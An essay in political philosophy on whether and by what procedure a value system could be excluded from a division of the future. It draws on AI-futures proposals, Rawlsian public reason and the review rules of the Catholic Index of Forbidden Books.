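# Public reasons, adversarial challenge and proof in decisions to exclude a value system

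## What it means to exclude a value system, and what a procedure could add

A value system is a connected set of moral, religious or political commitments that people, or other agents, can hold and act on. Excluding one means deciding to give it, or those who hold it, no share or say in an arrangement that stays open to others. Institutions have made such decisions for centuries. The Catholic Church kept an index of forbidden books, Germany's constitution lets a court ban political parties, and governments put organisations on terrorist lists.

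The same question has come up more recently in writing about artificial intelligence (AI). A number of philosophers and researchers expect AI to become far more capable than people, and expect decisions made around that time to settle much of the long-term future, including who gets to use the resources of other star systems. Since people disagree about what a good future would be, several of these writers have proposed dividing it among rival outlooks. Any such division needs a rule about which outlooks to include, and the writers have given the rule much less attention than the division.

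### Sharing the future by compromise

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two groups racing to build the first AI powerful enough to control the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each group has a 50% chance of winning and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each. If they settle instead, they remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects on which no large animal depends. The welfarists rate this result at about 60 because they get about 60% of what they wanted. The ecologists also rate it at about 60 because they care more about diversity and large animals than about total numbers. Both groups therefore do better by settling than by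 racing.

The gain exists because the groups care about different parts of the same thing. It can disappear for agents with increasing returns. For example, someone who values a happy mind by the square of its size would prefer a 50% chance of getting all reachable matter to a guarantee of getting half.

Other writers have applied the idea to the cosmos. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a bargain in which people with common-sense ethics get the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, get every other galaxy within reach. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) would keep Earth and its vicinity for humans and other existing life and devote the rest of the cosmos to optimising moral value. The forum essay *Stratified Utopia* describes a 99-to-1 split that leaves each side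 about 99% satisfied, because everyday human values need so little space.

A bargain like this doesn't require leaving anyone out. Tomasik acknowledges that shares would depend on power, and gives the example of a farmer who thinks Black Americans should be slaves. The compromise would be more than 99% against slavery, because the farmer's side has so little power. Many people will feel that this view should get no share, however much power its supporters have, and that feeling is the simplest case for exclusion.

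The arithmetic also gives a reason for caution. If the ecologists in the first example could have the welfarists declared intolerable, their own payoff would rise from 60 to 100. Parties to a compromise often have an incentive like this to judge their rivals intolerable, whether or not the rivals really are.

### Where exclusion enters

Moorhouse and MacAskill think compromise is the most likely route to a very good future, but they see serious obstacles, including threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he does, Bob ends up worse off than if Alice had not been there. On views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could wipe out most of the value of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether all parties would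 accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last.

Majority rule is another obstacle, because a majority could ban activities that it does not especially value but a minority values above everything else. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a shorter summary from Forethought, MacAskill compares this to the criminal bans on MDMA and psychedelics in most rich countries. To a hedonist, who thinks pleasure is what matters, these are arguably bans on the best goods money can buy.

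These two dangers call for opposite remedies. Stopping threats may require a body that can exclude a party, and a majority that controls such a body can use it against any minority it dislikes.

MacAskill's later work leans towards keeping options open. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) introduces that word for a halfway stage in which a society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what such a future would look like. MacAskill's provisional list of what such a society needs includes preserving optionality, so that a wide variety of futures stay possible; deliberation in which better arguments prevail over time; and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these structures. Excluding a value system is in tension with preserving optionality, but might be necessary for stability.

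In a comment on the forum version of MacAskill's essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), Wei Dai wrote that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. A footnote in that version mentions one possible design, the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own visions, people may leave as they wish, and no one may impose a vision on others. Even under this very permissive arrangement, an outlook that requires everyone to live by it cannot be fully realized.

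In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib would rather rely on existing institutions, namely democratically governed markets. Two of their arguments bear on exclusion. The first is that democracies correct errors, because every policy is provisional and losers accept defeat expecting to win later. The second is that democracies let groups with conflicting values compromise through voting, deliberation and rights that protect minorities. A permanent exclusion would remove the chance of winning later, on which the first argument depends.

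Goldstein and Salib worry that the goal of viatopia could justify a worse choice. MacAskill formally defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group with good morals seizes power and has a 20% chance of reaching that 50%, so the plan is worth 10% in expectation. A liberal path certain to reach 45% is worth far more, but only the seizure offers any chance of a formal viatopia. Goldstein and Salib do not claim that MacAskill would choose the seizure, only that his definition leaves this unclear.

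Their own paper also contains exclusions. If AIs can vote and are cheap to copy, whoever buys the most computing power could end up with the most votes. They list possible safeguards, including denying the vote to AIs that merely follow a particular human's orders, capping the AIs' total share of votes, and requiring "the installation of basic liberal values" in new AIs. They add that many of these rules would probably need constitutional protection against ordinary majorities. They present these as options that depend on further facts. But although they set out to defend pluralism, requiring liberal values in new AIs would fix in advance what some future voters may believe.

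### Four possible targets

An exclusion can target an act, an organisation, a person or an outlook. The American campaign against Mormon polygamy in the nineteenth century involved all four. Congress made plural marriage a crime, and later dissolved the Church's legal corporation and took the vote away from people who practised polygamy. In 1879 the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for bigamy on the ground that laws may govern practices but cannot interfere with mere belief. Yet the belief that God approved of plural marriage also gave way. Moorhouse and MacAskill recount that the Church's president, under intense federal pressure, announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, and that most Mormons now disapprove of it.

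Law deals mainly with the first three targets, for both practical and principled reasons. A court needs someone to notify, some conduct to prove and an order that somebody can obey. An outlook has no address or membership list, its adherents disagree about what it demands, and nobody has clear authority to speak for it or promise that it will change. Much of the evidence against it will also be a prediction about what its adherents would do with more power. As for principle, the European Convention on Human Rights lets states limit how people manifest a religion or belief, but not whether they hold one.

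Institutions that wanted to suppress an outlook have usually targeted something associated with it, such as a book, a party or a leader. Proposals to divide the future are unusual because they give shares to outlooks directly. Excluding an outlook also affects people who have done nothing, including those who hold a mild version of it.

### Mill's argument, and who writes the rule

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against silencing an opinion in *On Liberty* (1859). The opinion that the authorities want to suppress may be true. They deny this, but they are fallible, and by stopping everyone else from judging the question they treat their own certainty as absolute. Mill considered the objection that governments have to act on fallible judgments all the time, such as when they levy taxes or fight wars. He answered that we may rely on an opinion that has survived every opportunity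 to refute it, but we may not assume it is true in order to prevent its refutation.

Mill was writing about discussion, but his argument partly applies to denying an outlook a share of resources, even though that does not silence it. People who have lost their share have less chance to show that the decision was a mistake, and an irreversible decision cannot be corrected if the mistake is discovered later. MacAskill argues similarly in *Viatopia* that every generation has felt sure it knew what a perfect society would look like, and has been wrong in ways its descendants found obvious.

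A related worry is who writes the exclusion rule. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very advanced AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought faster. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) disliked the idea of giving more weight to wise and kind people, because programmers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into the system would be "taking over the world by proxy". Most readers would presumably object if those programmers came from al-Qaeda.

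The forum post *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* suggests instead counting only a small group, such as Nobel laureates in science. Its writer relies on a personal judgment that al-Qaeda's chosen group would be worse than humanity as a whole and that the laureates would be better. The judgment about al-Qaeda may be right, but al-Qaeda's programmers would be just as satisfied with their own judgment, and the post gives an outsider no way to tell the two cases apart. One commenter also saw no reason to think that great scientists are more likely to have good character.

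### Outlooks that threaten the arrangement

The main reply to all this is that some outlooks would destroy the arrangement if it let them in. The philosopher Robert Talisse goes further in *Democracy and Moral Conflict*. He says that every doctrine with a conception of toleration still treats some opposing doctrines as intolerable, though the number varies from one doctrine to another.

In a 2023 note added to Arbital's online reference entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky describes how a small minority could "steal the entire future" through bargaining, and credits Thomas Cederborg with the point. Suppose the parties bargain over the future, and a lottery makes one of them dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose also that 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and that any other dictator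 would deliver heaven. Failure to agree then gives the rest a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −100, for an expected value of −0.01. That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to give up everything than to let the talks fail.

This seems to me a strong case for some kind of safeguard, but a weaker case for exclusion than it first appears. Yudkowsky himself concluded that nobody should start the bargaining from a random dictator. A different fallback would weaken the 1% without anyone having to decide whose values are intolerable.

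Redesign presumably cannot fix some cases. Even in those, the claim that an outlook threatens the arrangement is largely a factual one, about what its holders would do if they could. A majority that simply disliked a minority would make the same claim, so someone has to find out whether it is true, and a procedure can help with that.

### Five parts of a procedure

A procedure cannot say what ought to count as intolerable. What it can do is make mistakes and abuses less likely once there is a test to apply. Five parts matter most:

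- Reasons: the decider publishes the grounds for the exclusion and the facts behind it. Which grounds may count is a dispute of its own, for instance when they are religious and the people affected do not share the religion.
- Challenge: someone whose task is to oppose the exclusion sees the case for it and answers it before the decider.
- Proof: a rule fixes who has to establish the case, and how firmly.
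- Independence: the decider gains nothing from the result and does not answer to anyone who does. The ecologists who stood to go from 60 to 100 would fail this test.
- Review: another body can correct the decision, and the excluded side has a way back in if the facts change or the original finding turns out to be wrong.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. When it falls on those who want the exclusion and they fail to prove their case, the respondent (the person, group or outlook they want to exclude) keeps its current standing. Reversing the burden would make the respondent prove itself harmless, which is close to impossible for an outlook, because no evidence can show that all its future adherents will refrain from harm.

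The standard of proof is how strongly the case must be established. Civil courts in England ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. Criminal courts there must be sure of guilt, traditionally called proof beyond reasonable doubt. Officials can often act on reasonable suspicion, a much lower standard. A higher standard means fewer wrongful exclusions but more wrongful admissions, so the right level depends on how bad each mistake would be.

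No detailed proposal for applying such a procedure to value systems has turned up, although one may well exist. Some recent AI research is related. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey attempts to make language models reflect human disagreement. One aim they describe is to cover the range of viewpoints on an issue that people have confirmed as relevant or defensible, but this leaves open how someone could contest the rejection of a viewpoint. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) uses the term "procedural pluralism" for pluralism in who has authority over matters such as categories, evidence, revision and appeal. Some of these matters are also relevant here, but the paper is concerned with how developers build AI systems.

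The Arbital entry describes the nearest thing to an exclusion procedure. It addresses the fear that most of humanity might, even on reflection, endorse a world where they could own and hurt artificial people. The AI would first work out the extrapolated volition of everyone on Earth, then approve or reject the result using the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution. After a rejection, the AI would repeat the calculation for everyone, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. It would check the new result against the contributors' volition in the same way, and shut down safely if that led to a second rejection.

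The entry defends this filter as poetic justice, because those who think it fine to act unilaterally can hardly complain when others unilaterally leave them out. The criterion is clear and fairly narrow, but the entry describes little procedure for applying it. It makes no provision for stating reasons in a particular case, or for anyone to argue for the parts that the AI would drop. It does not specify how confident the AI must be about what someone would do with unchecked power. The project's sponsors are the only check, and the entry describes no way to appeal an exclusion or readmit an excluded outlook.

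## Which reasons may count: public reason and the people it leaves out

Publishing the reasons for an exclusion does little good if only the decider's own side could accept them. A council of bishops could explain why an outlook is heretical, but an atheist who holds that outlook would still have no reason to accept the exclusion. Public reason is the requirement that coercive decisions rest on grounds that people with different outlooks could accept. The American philosopher John Rawls gave the idea its best-known form in *Political Liberalism* (1993), and most later writers build on his version or argue against it.

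### Rawls's account

Rawls begins with the observation that when a state leaves people free to make up their own minds, they disagree about God, morality and how to live, even when they are intelligent, informed and sincere. He calls the causes of this disagreement the burdens of judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists among these causes conflicting evidence, vague concepts, differences over how much weight each consideration deserves, and the influence of a person's whole life on how they read the evidence. Rawls calls such disagreement reasonable and expects it to last as long as people are free.

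Laws coerce people who object to them, and Rawls thinks that citizens of a democracy owe one another an explanation for this. On fundamental questions, they should be able to support their position with political values that all reasonable citizens share, such as equal basic liberties and equality of opportunity, together with ordinary rules of evidence and uncontroversial science. Rawls calls this moral duty the duty of civility. Nobody may enforce it by law, and it applies most strongly to judges, officials and candidates. People may still argue from scripture in politics, provided they add public reasons in due course.

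Rawls applies the duty to constitutional essentials, such as who may vote, and to matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of income and wealth. A decision to deny an outlook any say or any share of resources seems to involve both.

Public reasons have to be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, and Rawls uses "reasonable" in a special sense. Badano and Nuti (2024) reconstruct that sense in *Politicizing Political Liberalism* as having two parts. First, reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation between free and equal persons, and to keep to those terms if others do. Second, they recognise the burdens of judgment and so accept that nobody should settle fundamental political questions by appeal to a religion or philosophy that other reasonable people reject. Someone can therefore believe very odd things and still be reasonable, while a brilliant theologian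 who wants the state to enforce the true faith is unreasonable even if the faith is true.

Some people in any society will hold doctrines that reject these ideas. In a footnote, Rawls writes that this leaves everyone else with "the practical task of containing them—like war and disease". Containment is meant to stop such doctrines from overturning political justice, so the remark does not clearly justify acting against a doctrine that has no prospect of doing that. Badano and Nuti point out that Rawls never discussed in detail what containment should involve.

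### Shared reasons and separate reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* neutrally states a principle that Rawls's followers and critics share, that a coercive law is justified to a public if and only if each member has sufficient reason to endorse it. The two sides disagree about whether that reason may differ from one member to the next.

The consensus version of public reason requires everyone's reason for accepting a law to come from a shared set. In its strictest form, all members must accept the law for the same reason. Rawls seems to have held a weaker form, in which Albert may support a law for the sake of equal opportunity and Betty may support it for the sake of religious freedom, as long as everybody recognises both values as relevant.

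The convergence version, which the philosopher Gerald Gaus did most to develop, allows Albert and Betty each to rely on a reason from their own religion that has no force for the other. Similarly, two people can both gain from swapping apples for bananas without understanding each other's tastes. But many convergence theorists require a reason to be intelligible, meaning that other people can see why it counts as a reason by its holder's standards.

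Gaus also replaces Rawls's reasonable citizens with a wider group, the "Members of the Public", who believe what real people would have good grounds to believe after a respectable amount of reasoning from their own starting points. They differ a great deal, even about justice, so each has something close to a veto, and critics object that hardly any law would survive. Gaus replies that most people rank several imperfect rules above having no rule, so a rule can pass even if many would have preferred a different one.

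The German philosopher Rainer Forst argues that everyone subject to power has a basic right to justification, without first having to pass a test of reasonableness. The justification must be reciprocal, meaning that nobody may claim a privilege they deny to others or assume that others share their values. It must also be general, taking account of objections from everyone affected. Besch, in *Public justification, political values, and domination*, lists Forst among the theorists who hold that power dominates people unless it can be justified to them.

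### Four grounds for exclusion

Suppose someone proposes to deny an outlook its share in a division of the future because it is blasphemous. The consensus version rejects this reason because many reasonable people do not share the religion. The convergence version allows a believer to rely on it, but the exclusion also binds the people it shuts out, so they need a sufficient reason of their own to endorse it, and they almost certainly have none. Both versions therefore reject the exclusion. They disagree when a believer objects to any arrangement that reserves resources for blasphemers. A consensus theorist can set this objection aside, but a convergence theorist has to count it and can only hope that the believer prefers such an arrangement to no arrangement at all.

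The charge that an outlook is false runs into trouble sooner, because rival religions and moralities cannot all be true. A decider who applied this ground evenly would exclude all of them except perhaps one, and people would disagree about which. Mill's warning about authorities who treat their own certainty as absolute applies here too. Consensus theorists leave the truth of religions and philosophies out of the argument, and compare this to courts, which refuse hearsay even though they care about the truth. They do admit facts that ordinary evidence can settle, so they could consider a charge that an outlook relies on a fabricated medical study. But the fabrication would not by itself show why the outlook's adherents should lose their share.

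The convergence version protects an outlook from this charge less than one might expect. If a respectable amount of reasoning would lead adherents to abandon the outlook, their idealised counterparts have already done so and may not object to the exclusion. Somebody then has to judge what the adherents would believe if they reasoned better, and the party seeking exclusion will usually think the answer is obvious. *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* discusses a dilemma of this kind posed by the philosopher Steven Wall. If everyone must agree that a law is publicly justified, the result may be anarchy. If they need not agree, the state is acting on a verdict that some citizens dispute, which looks inconsistent with the theory. The paper defends acting on the correct verdict despite the dispute, but in an exclusion the dispute is often about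 which verdict is correct.

That adherents would subjugate others is the charge that best suits the consensus version of public reason. Reasonable citizens all accept that persons are free and equal, so they can all recognise this charge as a reason for exclusion. Germany's constitution relies on a similar reason when it permits bans on parties that seek to undermine the free democratic order. The accusers still have to prove their prediction with evidence that people outside their camp can check.

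Michael Sandel, in a review of *Political Liberalism*, doubted that shared political values could settle this much. In 1858 the American senator Stephen Douglas argued that national policy should stay neutral on slavery because Americans disagreed about it. Sandel asked how political liberalism could oppose slavery without presupposing some comprehensive moral view. A political liberal could answer that enslaved people are persons, and therefore free and equal, but Rawls draws that idea from the public culture of a modern democracy, and it is doubtful that America had such a culture in 1858. The philosopher Jonathan Quong avoids the problem by defining reasonable citizens through a moral ideal, whatever a particular society believes, but this means starting from a moral premise that some people reject.

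Convergence has surprising difficulty justifying the exclusion of a value system that endorses subjugation. The likely victims have excellent reasons to support the exclusion, but the would-be masters also belong to Gaus's public, unless respectable reasoning would change their minds. Critics worry that, with only modest idealisation, even laws against racial discrimination might fail to be justified. Gaus's point about imperfect rules helps somewhat. Someone who would like to rule others has reason to accept a rule that forbids everyone to subjugate anyone, because without it they might end up among the ruled. It is much less clear that they have reason to accept a rule that removes their own share because of what they believe. Convergence therefore supports a ban on subjugation more readily than the exclusion of a value system that endorses it.

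The charge that an outlook would create great suffering for unwilling citizens is argued in much the same way as the charge of subjugation. If adherents would hurt only themselves, for example through extreme fasting, the charge rests on a view about how to live, and the consensus version of public reason rules out such a charge.

Animals are a harder case because people who agree that gratuitous harm is wrong can still disagree about which creatures can suffer it. Rawls listed the treatment of animals among the questions that public reason might not be able to answer. The animal welfarists in Tomasik's example could accuse the deep ecologists of preserving enormous suffering in the wild. On the consensus version, there may be no shared value that settles the matter. On the convergence version, utilitarians and Buddhists could support the charge for their own reasons, but the ecologists could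 reject it for theirs. When public reason can't settle a question, some of its defenders would rather postpone the decision, look for an accommodation or draw lots than decide by one side's doctrine. Postponing seems the best of these when the exclusion would be permanent.

Artificial minds raise a similar problem. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems would raise the question of personhood if they had what Rawls called the two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. A different argument would be needed for a system that could suffer but lacked these powers.

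Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on acceptable values, has also sought grounds that people with different outlooks could accept. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses principles of justice that people with different doctrines each endorse, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. One difficulty is that public ideas of justice vary between societies, while advanced AI may be a global technology. Human rights look more promising, because people in most places agree that individuals deserve some protection from physical violence. That agreement could support excluding an outlook whose adherents plan violence, but not one accused only of blasphemy or falsehood. According to *Justice After Identity* (2026), human preferences are evidence about how an AI should behave but cannot be the final standard, so alignment needs a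 procedure for distinguishing legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. An accuser required to show preventable harm would have to prove both that the harm is likely and that exclusion would prevent it.

### Who belongs to the audience

Nobody thinks that a law against murder needs the agreement of people who want to commit murder. Almost every theory of public reason therefore limits whose agreement counts. This may cause little trouble for ordinary laws, but it can settle a decision about exclusion in advance. Suppose the accusers say that an outlook rejects the equality of persons. If they are right, its adherents are unreasonable in Rawls's sense, and nobody owes them a justification. Nobody then has to answer their objections either, including the one they will probably raise first, that the accusers have misdescribed them.

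Rawls's state coerces unreasonable people along with everyone else, yet only the agreement of reasonable people counts towards its legitimacy. Critics such as the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, who raised the objection in 2000, regard this as unequal treatment. Besch adds that the unreasonable are a mixed group, which includes respectable people who reject parts of Rawls's theory on respectable grounds. Besch also finds the theory circular. Rawls gives certain political values their authority because all reasonable citizens can accept them, but he counts people as reasonable partly because they accept those values.

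Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, examines whose acceptance should count by replacing "reasonable citizens" with an unspecified group, C. Under the resulting principle, no doctrine may serve as a premise in political justification unless it is acceptable to everyone in C, and no one else's acceptance is required. Since the principle is itself such a premise, it too must be acceptable to everyone in C. If C is the set of all redheads, the principle rules itself out, because many redheads will deny that redheads alone should have a veto. To avoid this, C must be insular, meaning that each member recognises the veto of all the other members and of nobody outside.

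Many groups could meet this condition. Estlund's example is the Branch Davidians, a sect that lost many members in a battle with federal authorities at Waco, Texas, in 1993. If every Branch Davidian believes that only Branch Davidians have a veto, their version of the principle meets the condition as easily as Rawls's does. Paul Billingham gives the less unusual example of perfectionist liberals, who think the state should help people lead good lives. They could define their own audience and claim equally well to justify their laws to all reasonable citizens.

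Acceptance within a group cannot decide between such rivals, so Estlund concludes that political liberals must assert that their choice of audience is the true one, even if they avoid claims about truth everywhere else. Siscoe and Schaefer argue instead that political liberalism can remain non-committal about truth. Estlund seems right at least that officials who exclude an outlook as unreasonable cannot defend the decision by saying that all reasonable people agree with it. They have to name the moral premise they rely on and argue for it.

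Estlund also observes that no one is always reasonable, so nobody's objections are decisive regardless of their grounds. "Reasonable people" can therefore mean people when they are being reasonable. If so, someone with repugnant views can still make a good objection, for example that the accusers forged a document. Decision-makers could hear everyone and assess each objection, instead of first deciding whose objections count. Forst's requirement of reciprocity offers one way to assess them. A would-be ruler's complaint that equality would end their dominance would be heard and then rejected, because the ruler is claiming a privilege that they deny to others.

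Wall's best-known objection would discredit public reason altogether. Bespalov (2021) sets it out in *Against Public Reason's Alleged Self-Defeat*. According to the principle of public reason, coercive laws are legitimate only if their justification rests on reasons that all may reasonably be expected to accept. The objection is that the principle must satisfy this condition too, and does not. Its usual justification is equal respect for persons, but some people give equal respect a lower priority or deny that it leads to this principle.

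One reply is that only reasonable people need to accept the principle, which brings back the problem of the audience. Sameer Bajaj replies that the principle does not apply to itself because it is a standard of political morality, not a law. Bespalov thinks this concedes too much, because if the principle can never become law, ignoring it must always remain legal. Kevin Vallier argues that the original objection would matter only if some critically important law depended on the principle, and that people nearly always have other reasons to support such laws. Bespalov's own answer is that people can accept the principle if they think it wrong to impose their morality through the state. On this view, those who disagree treat politics as war, and enforcing the principle against them is a war that the others cannot avoid.

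Vallier's reply is probably the most useful for decisions about exclusion, because it suggests which grounds to avoid. If officials exclude an outlook simply for rejecting public reason, they depend entirely on the contested principle, and Wall's objection applies fully. They have plenty of other justification if they exclude it because its adherents plan to enslave their neighbours. Bespalov's answer is riskier, since the accusers would decide who is at war. Rejecting public reason is poor evidence of being at war. Franz Mang, whom Bespalov quotes, notes that Wall and Joseph Raz, two leading critics of public reason, generally endorse tolerance and mutual respect.

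### What unreasonable people keep

Quong accepts that unreasonable people do not belong to the audience, but says in an interview with Richard Marshall, *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, that they remain members of the political community, with the same entitlements as everyone else. They lack only a protected right to act for unreasonable ends. Quong's example is a neo-Nazi march proclaiming that other citizens lack equal standing, which Quong compares to stealing from people on the ground that their interests do not matter. Even so, Quong would be very wary of letting the state stop the march, because governments can abuse any power over what minorities say and do.

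This answers part of Friedman's complaint. The neo-Nazi keeps the vote, the right to a fair trial and a fair share of resources, but still has no say in justifying the principles that define those rights. Quong's distinction also leaves open who decides whether an aim is unreasonable. The march is an easy case because the marchers announce their aim, but many people facing exclusion will deny the aim their accusers attribute to them.

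If a division of the future followed Quong's approach, it would exclude few people for their values alone. People with unreasonable values would receive a share, and the law would stop them from using it to dominate others. The approach fits less well if shares go directly to outlooks, because an outlook has no citizenship to justify its share. Giving the shares to people instead would avoid this problem, but it might not be enough against adherents who would turn any resources into weapons. The argument for withholding a share in advance is stronger in that case.

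Badano and Nuti propose an order for measures against unreasonable views. The state may use soft measures, such as the school curriculum, at any time. When democratic institutions start to weaken, citizens, political parties and city governments should work against unreasonable views through persuasion and politics. The state may use legal repression only against a real threat to those institutions, and only if softer measures have already been tried. They accept that every regime will coerce some people without justifying itself to them. They also think most supporters of right-wing populism do not realise that their views are unreasonable, which is one reason to try persuasion first.

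Quong's distinction between having rights and having a right to pursue unreasonable ends survives these objections, but it should be joined to a right to a hearing. Before people lose anything for being unreasonable, they should be able to contest that description in front of someone who has not already accepted it. Someone wrongly accused of being a would-be tyrant may have evidence that nobody else has, even though nobody has to convince a real one that tyranny is wrong.

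## Condemning books: the Roman Index and its hearing rules

For about four centuries the Catholic Church kept the Roman *Index of Forbidden Books*, a list of books that its members could not read without permission. It usually condemned a book without hearing the author. The Index is a closer parallel to excluding a value system than most legal cases are, because the officials were judging ideas rather than anyone's conduct.

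Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of forbidden books in 1559. The Roman Inquisition, also known as the Holy Office, was already responsible for heresy, and in 1571 Pius V added a second department of cardinals, the Congregation of the Index, to deal only with books. Over time the Index included works by Descartes, Locke, Hume, Kant and John Stuart Mill. Paul VI abolished it in 1966, which ended its legal force, but the Church still regarded it as morally binding, as Pillari (2017) explains in *The Current Juridic and Moral Value of the Index of Forbidden Books*.

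By the eighteenth century many people thought the proceedings behind the bans were inscrutable and unjust, according to the University of Münster's *Benedikt XIV. und die Reform des Buchzensurverfahrens*. Pope Benedict XIV, who had reviewed books for both departments before his election, responded in 1753 by setting out the procedure in a constitution, or papal law, called "Sollicita ac provida". In the text, which Boudinhon reprints in *La nouvelle législation de l'Index*, Benedict mentions complaints that the tribunals acted rashly and replies that they had long followed these rules or equivalent ones.

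### One book's path to the list

Suppose someone denounces a book by a Catholic author to the Congregation of the Index. The secretary asks the denouncer for reasons, reads the book and consults two consultors, the Congregation's expert advisers. If they think the complaint has substance, a reviewer who knows the subject writes a critique, citing the page of each error. A group of consultors then compares the critique with the book and records its opinions.

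If the reviewer wants a ban, a second reviewer has to examine the book, even when all the consultors agree with the first. The second reviewer receives the first critique without its writer's name, so as to feel free to disagree. If both reviewers favour a ban, their critiques go to the cardinals. If the second would let the book pass, a third reviewer receives both critiques, again without names. If the third sides with the first reviewer and the consultors, the case goes straight to the cardinals. Otherwise the consultors vote again before the cardinals do. After the cardinals vote, the secretary takes the case to the pope, who must approve every ban.

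In *The Roman Index of Forbidden Books*, Betten (1909), a Jesuit defending the Index to American Catholics, describes the procedure in the early twentieth century. At the consultors' meeting, the reviewer spoke first and the others followed, starting with the youngest, which presumably made it easier for junior members to disagree with senior ones. At least ten days had to pass before the cardinals voted.

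Betten lists four possible verdicts: condemned, dismissed, forbidden until amended, and postponed. Benedict wanted the cardinals to choose "forbidden until amended" for a book by a respected Catholic author unless there was a serious reason not to. They would then hold back the decree and tell the author or a representative which passages to change. If a corrected edition appeared, they dropped the decree, unless many copies of the original were already circulating. In that case they banned the original and expressly allowed the new edition.

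A book could also come off the list. Leo XIII removed about a thousand titles when he revised the Index at the end of the nineteenth century. Betten explains that the Church removed books that had stopped being dangerous or that everyone had forgotten, and denies that this implied any criticism of the officials who had banned them.

Benedict also told reviewers not to seek a condemnation by every available means. They had to read the whole book and compare its passages, because a remark that looks heretical in one chapter may prove harmless when another chapter explains it. A reviewer who lacked the expertise to judge a book had to admit it and ask for a replacement. Reviewers also had to put aside loyalty to their nation, family, religious order or school of thought, and judge only by the common doctrine of the Church. If a Catholic author with a sound reputation had written something ambiguous,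 fairness required reviewers to interpret it favorably as far as they could.

Most of these rules would suit anyone who has to judge an outlook from its texts. However, the second reviewer and the generous reading of ambiguous passages were only for Catholic authors. Officials could skip the more careful steps and ban a book once they had established that it encouraged vice, or that a heretic had deliberately used it to teach something contrary to dogma.

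The same was true of hearings. Benedict knew that authors complained of being condemned unheard, and replied that no hearing was necessary. But when a Catholic author was well known and the book could be useful once corrected, he strongly wished the Congregation to continue its frequent practice of either hearing an author who wanted to defend the book or appointing a consultor to defend it. Authors had no right to this, and it did not extend to obscure authors or Protestants.

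### What extra reviewers add

The second and third reviewers could greatly reduce the risk of condemning a sound book. Suppose each reviewer condemns a sound book 20% of the time, independently of the others. The first two would both condemn it in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). In another 3.2%, the first would condemn it, the second would clear it and the third would condemn it (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Two reviewers would therefore condemn a sound book 7.2% of the time, compared with 20% for a single reviewer.

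This adds few wrongful admissions. If each reviewer wrongly clears a bad book 20% of the time, the three-reviewer system clears 23.2% of bad books. The system reduces wrongful bans much more than it increases wrongful admissions because Benedict required a second opinion only when the first reviewer wanted a ban.

This result depends on the reviewers' mistakes being independent, and reviewers who share a doctrine will tend to make the same ones. Suppose their common beliefs lead all of them to see heresy in 10% of sound books. On the remaining sound books they err independently about 11% of the time, so each reviewer still has an overall error rate of 20%. Two reviewers now go against a sound book about 12.1% of the time, and adding more reviewers can't bring the figure below 10%. If all their mistakes come from the shared doctrine, extra reviewers don't reduce the error rate.

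Removing names stops the second reviewer from deferring to a famous colleague, but the reviewer still starts with a written case for condemnation and no comparable defence of the book.

A defender of the Index could reply that Catholic doctrine was the standard, so a reviewer who applied it correctly was not making a mistake. For the Church's purposes, this is a fair answer. Benedict worried mainly about reviewers who confused the opinions of their own order with the doctrine of the whole Church, and a reviewer from a different order might well catch that error. Hubert Wolf, a priest and church historian, told the magazine America in 2005 that Jesuits and Dominicans dominated the consultors and that each tried not to be outnumbered.

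But having both Jesuits and Dominicans on the panel provides little protection when the dispute is about the doctrine itself. The Index listed the German historian Leopold von Ranke's history of the popes. According to the University of Münster's *Rankes 'Päpste' auf dem Index*, the book's strictly historical view of the papacy seemed incompatible with the timeless image of the Church that the papacy promoted. Reviewers from every order could have accepted that image. A panel deciding whether to exclude a value system would have the same problem if its members came from rival outlooks that shared the disputed premise.

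### What the archives showed

The Vatican opened the records of both departments to researchers in 1998. Wolf, who had received special access in 1992, led a long project at the University of Münster to catalogue them. The project's final report, the DFG's *The Roman Congregations of the Inquisition and the Index, 1542-1966*, records about 4,750 censorship cases before the Inquisition and 978 sessions of the Congregation of the Index from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century. The team also compiled biographies of about 2,240 cardinals, officials and reviewers.

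Officials cleared a surprising number of books. The historians believed that officials had examined about twice as many works as they banned, according to Expatica's *Vatican opens up secrets of forbidden books list* (2005). The Church never announced when it had cleared a book, and authors usually did not know that anyone was examining their work.

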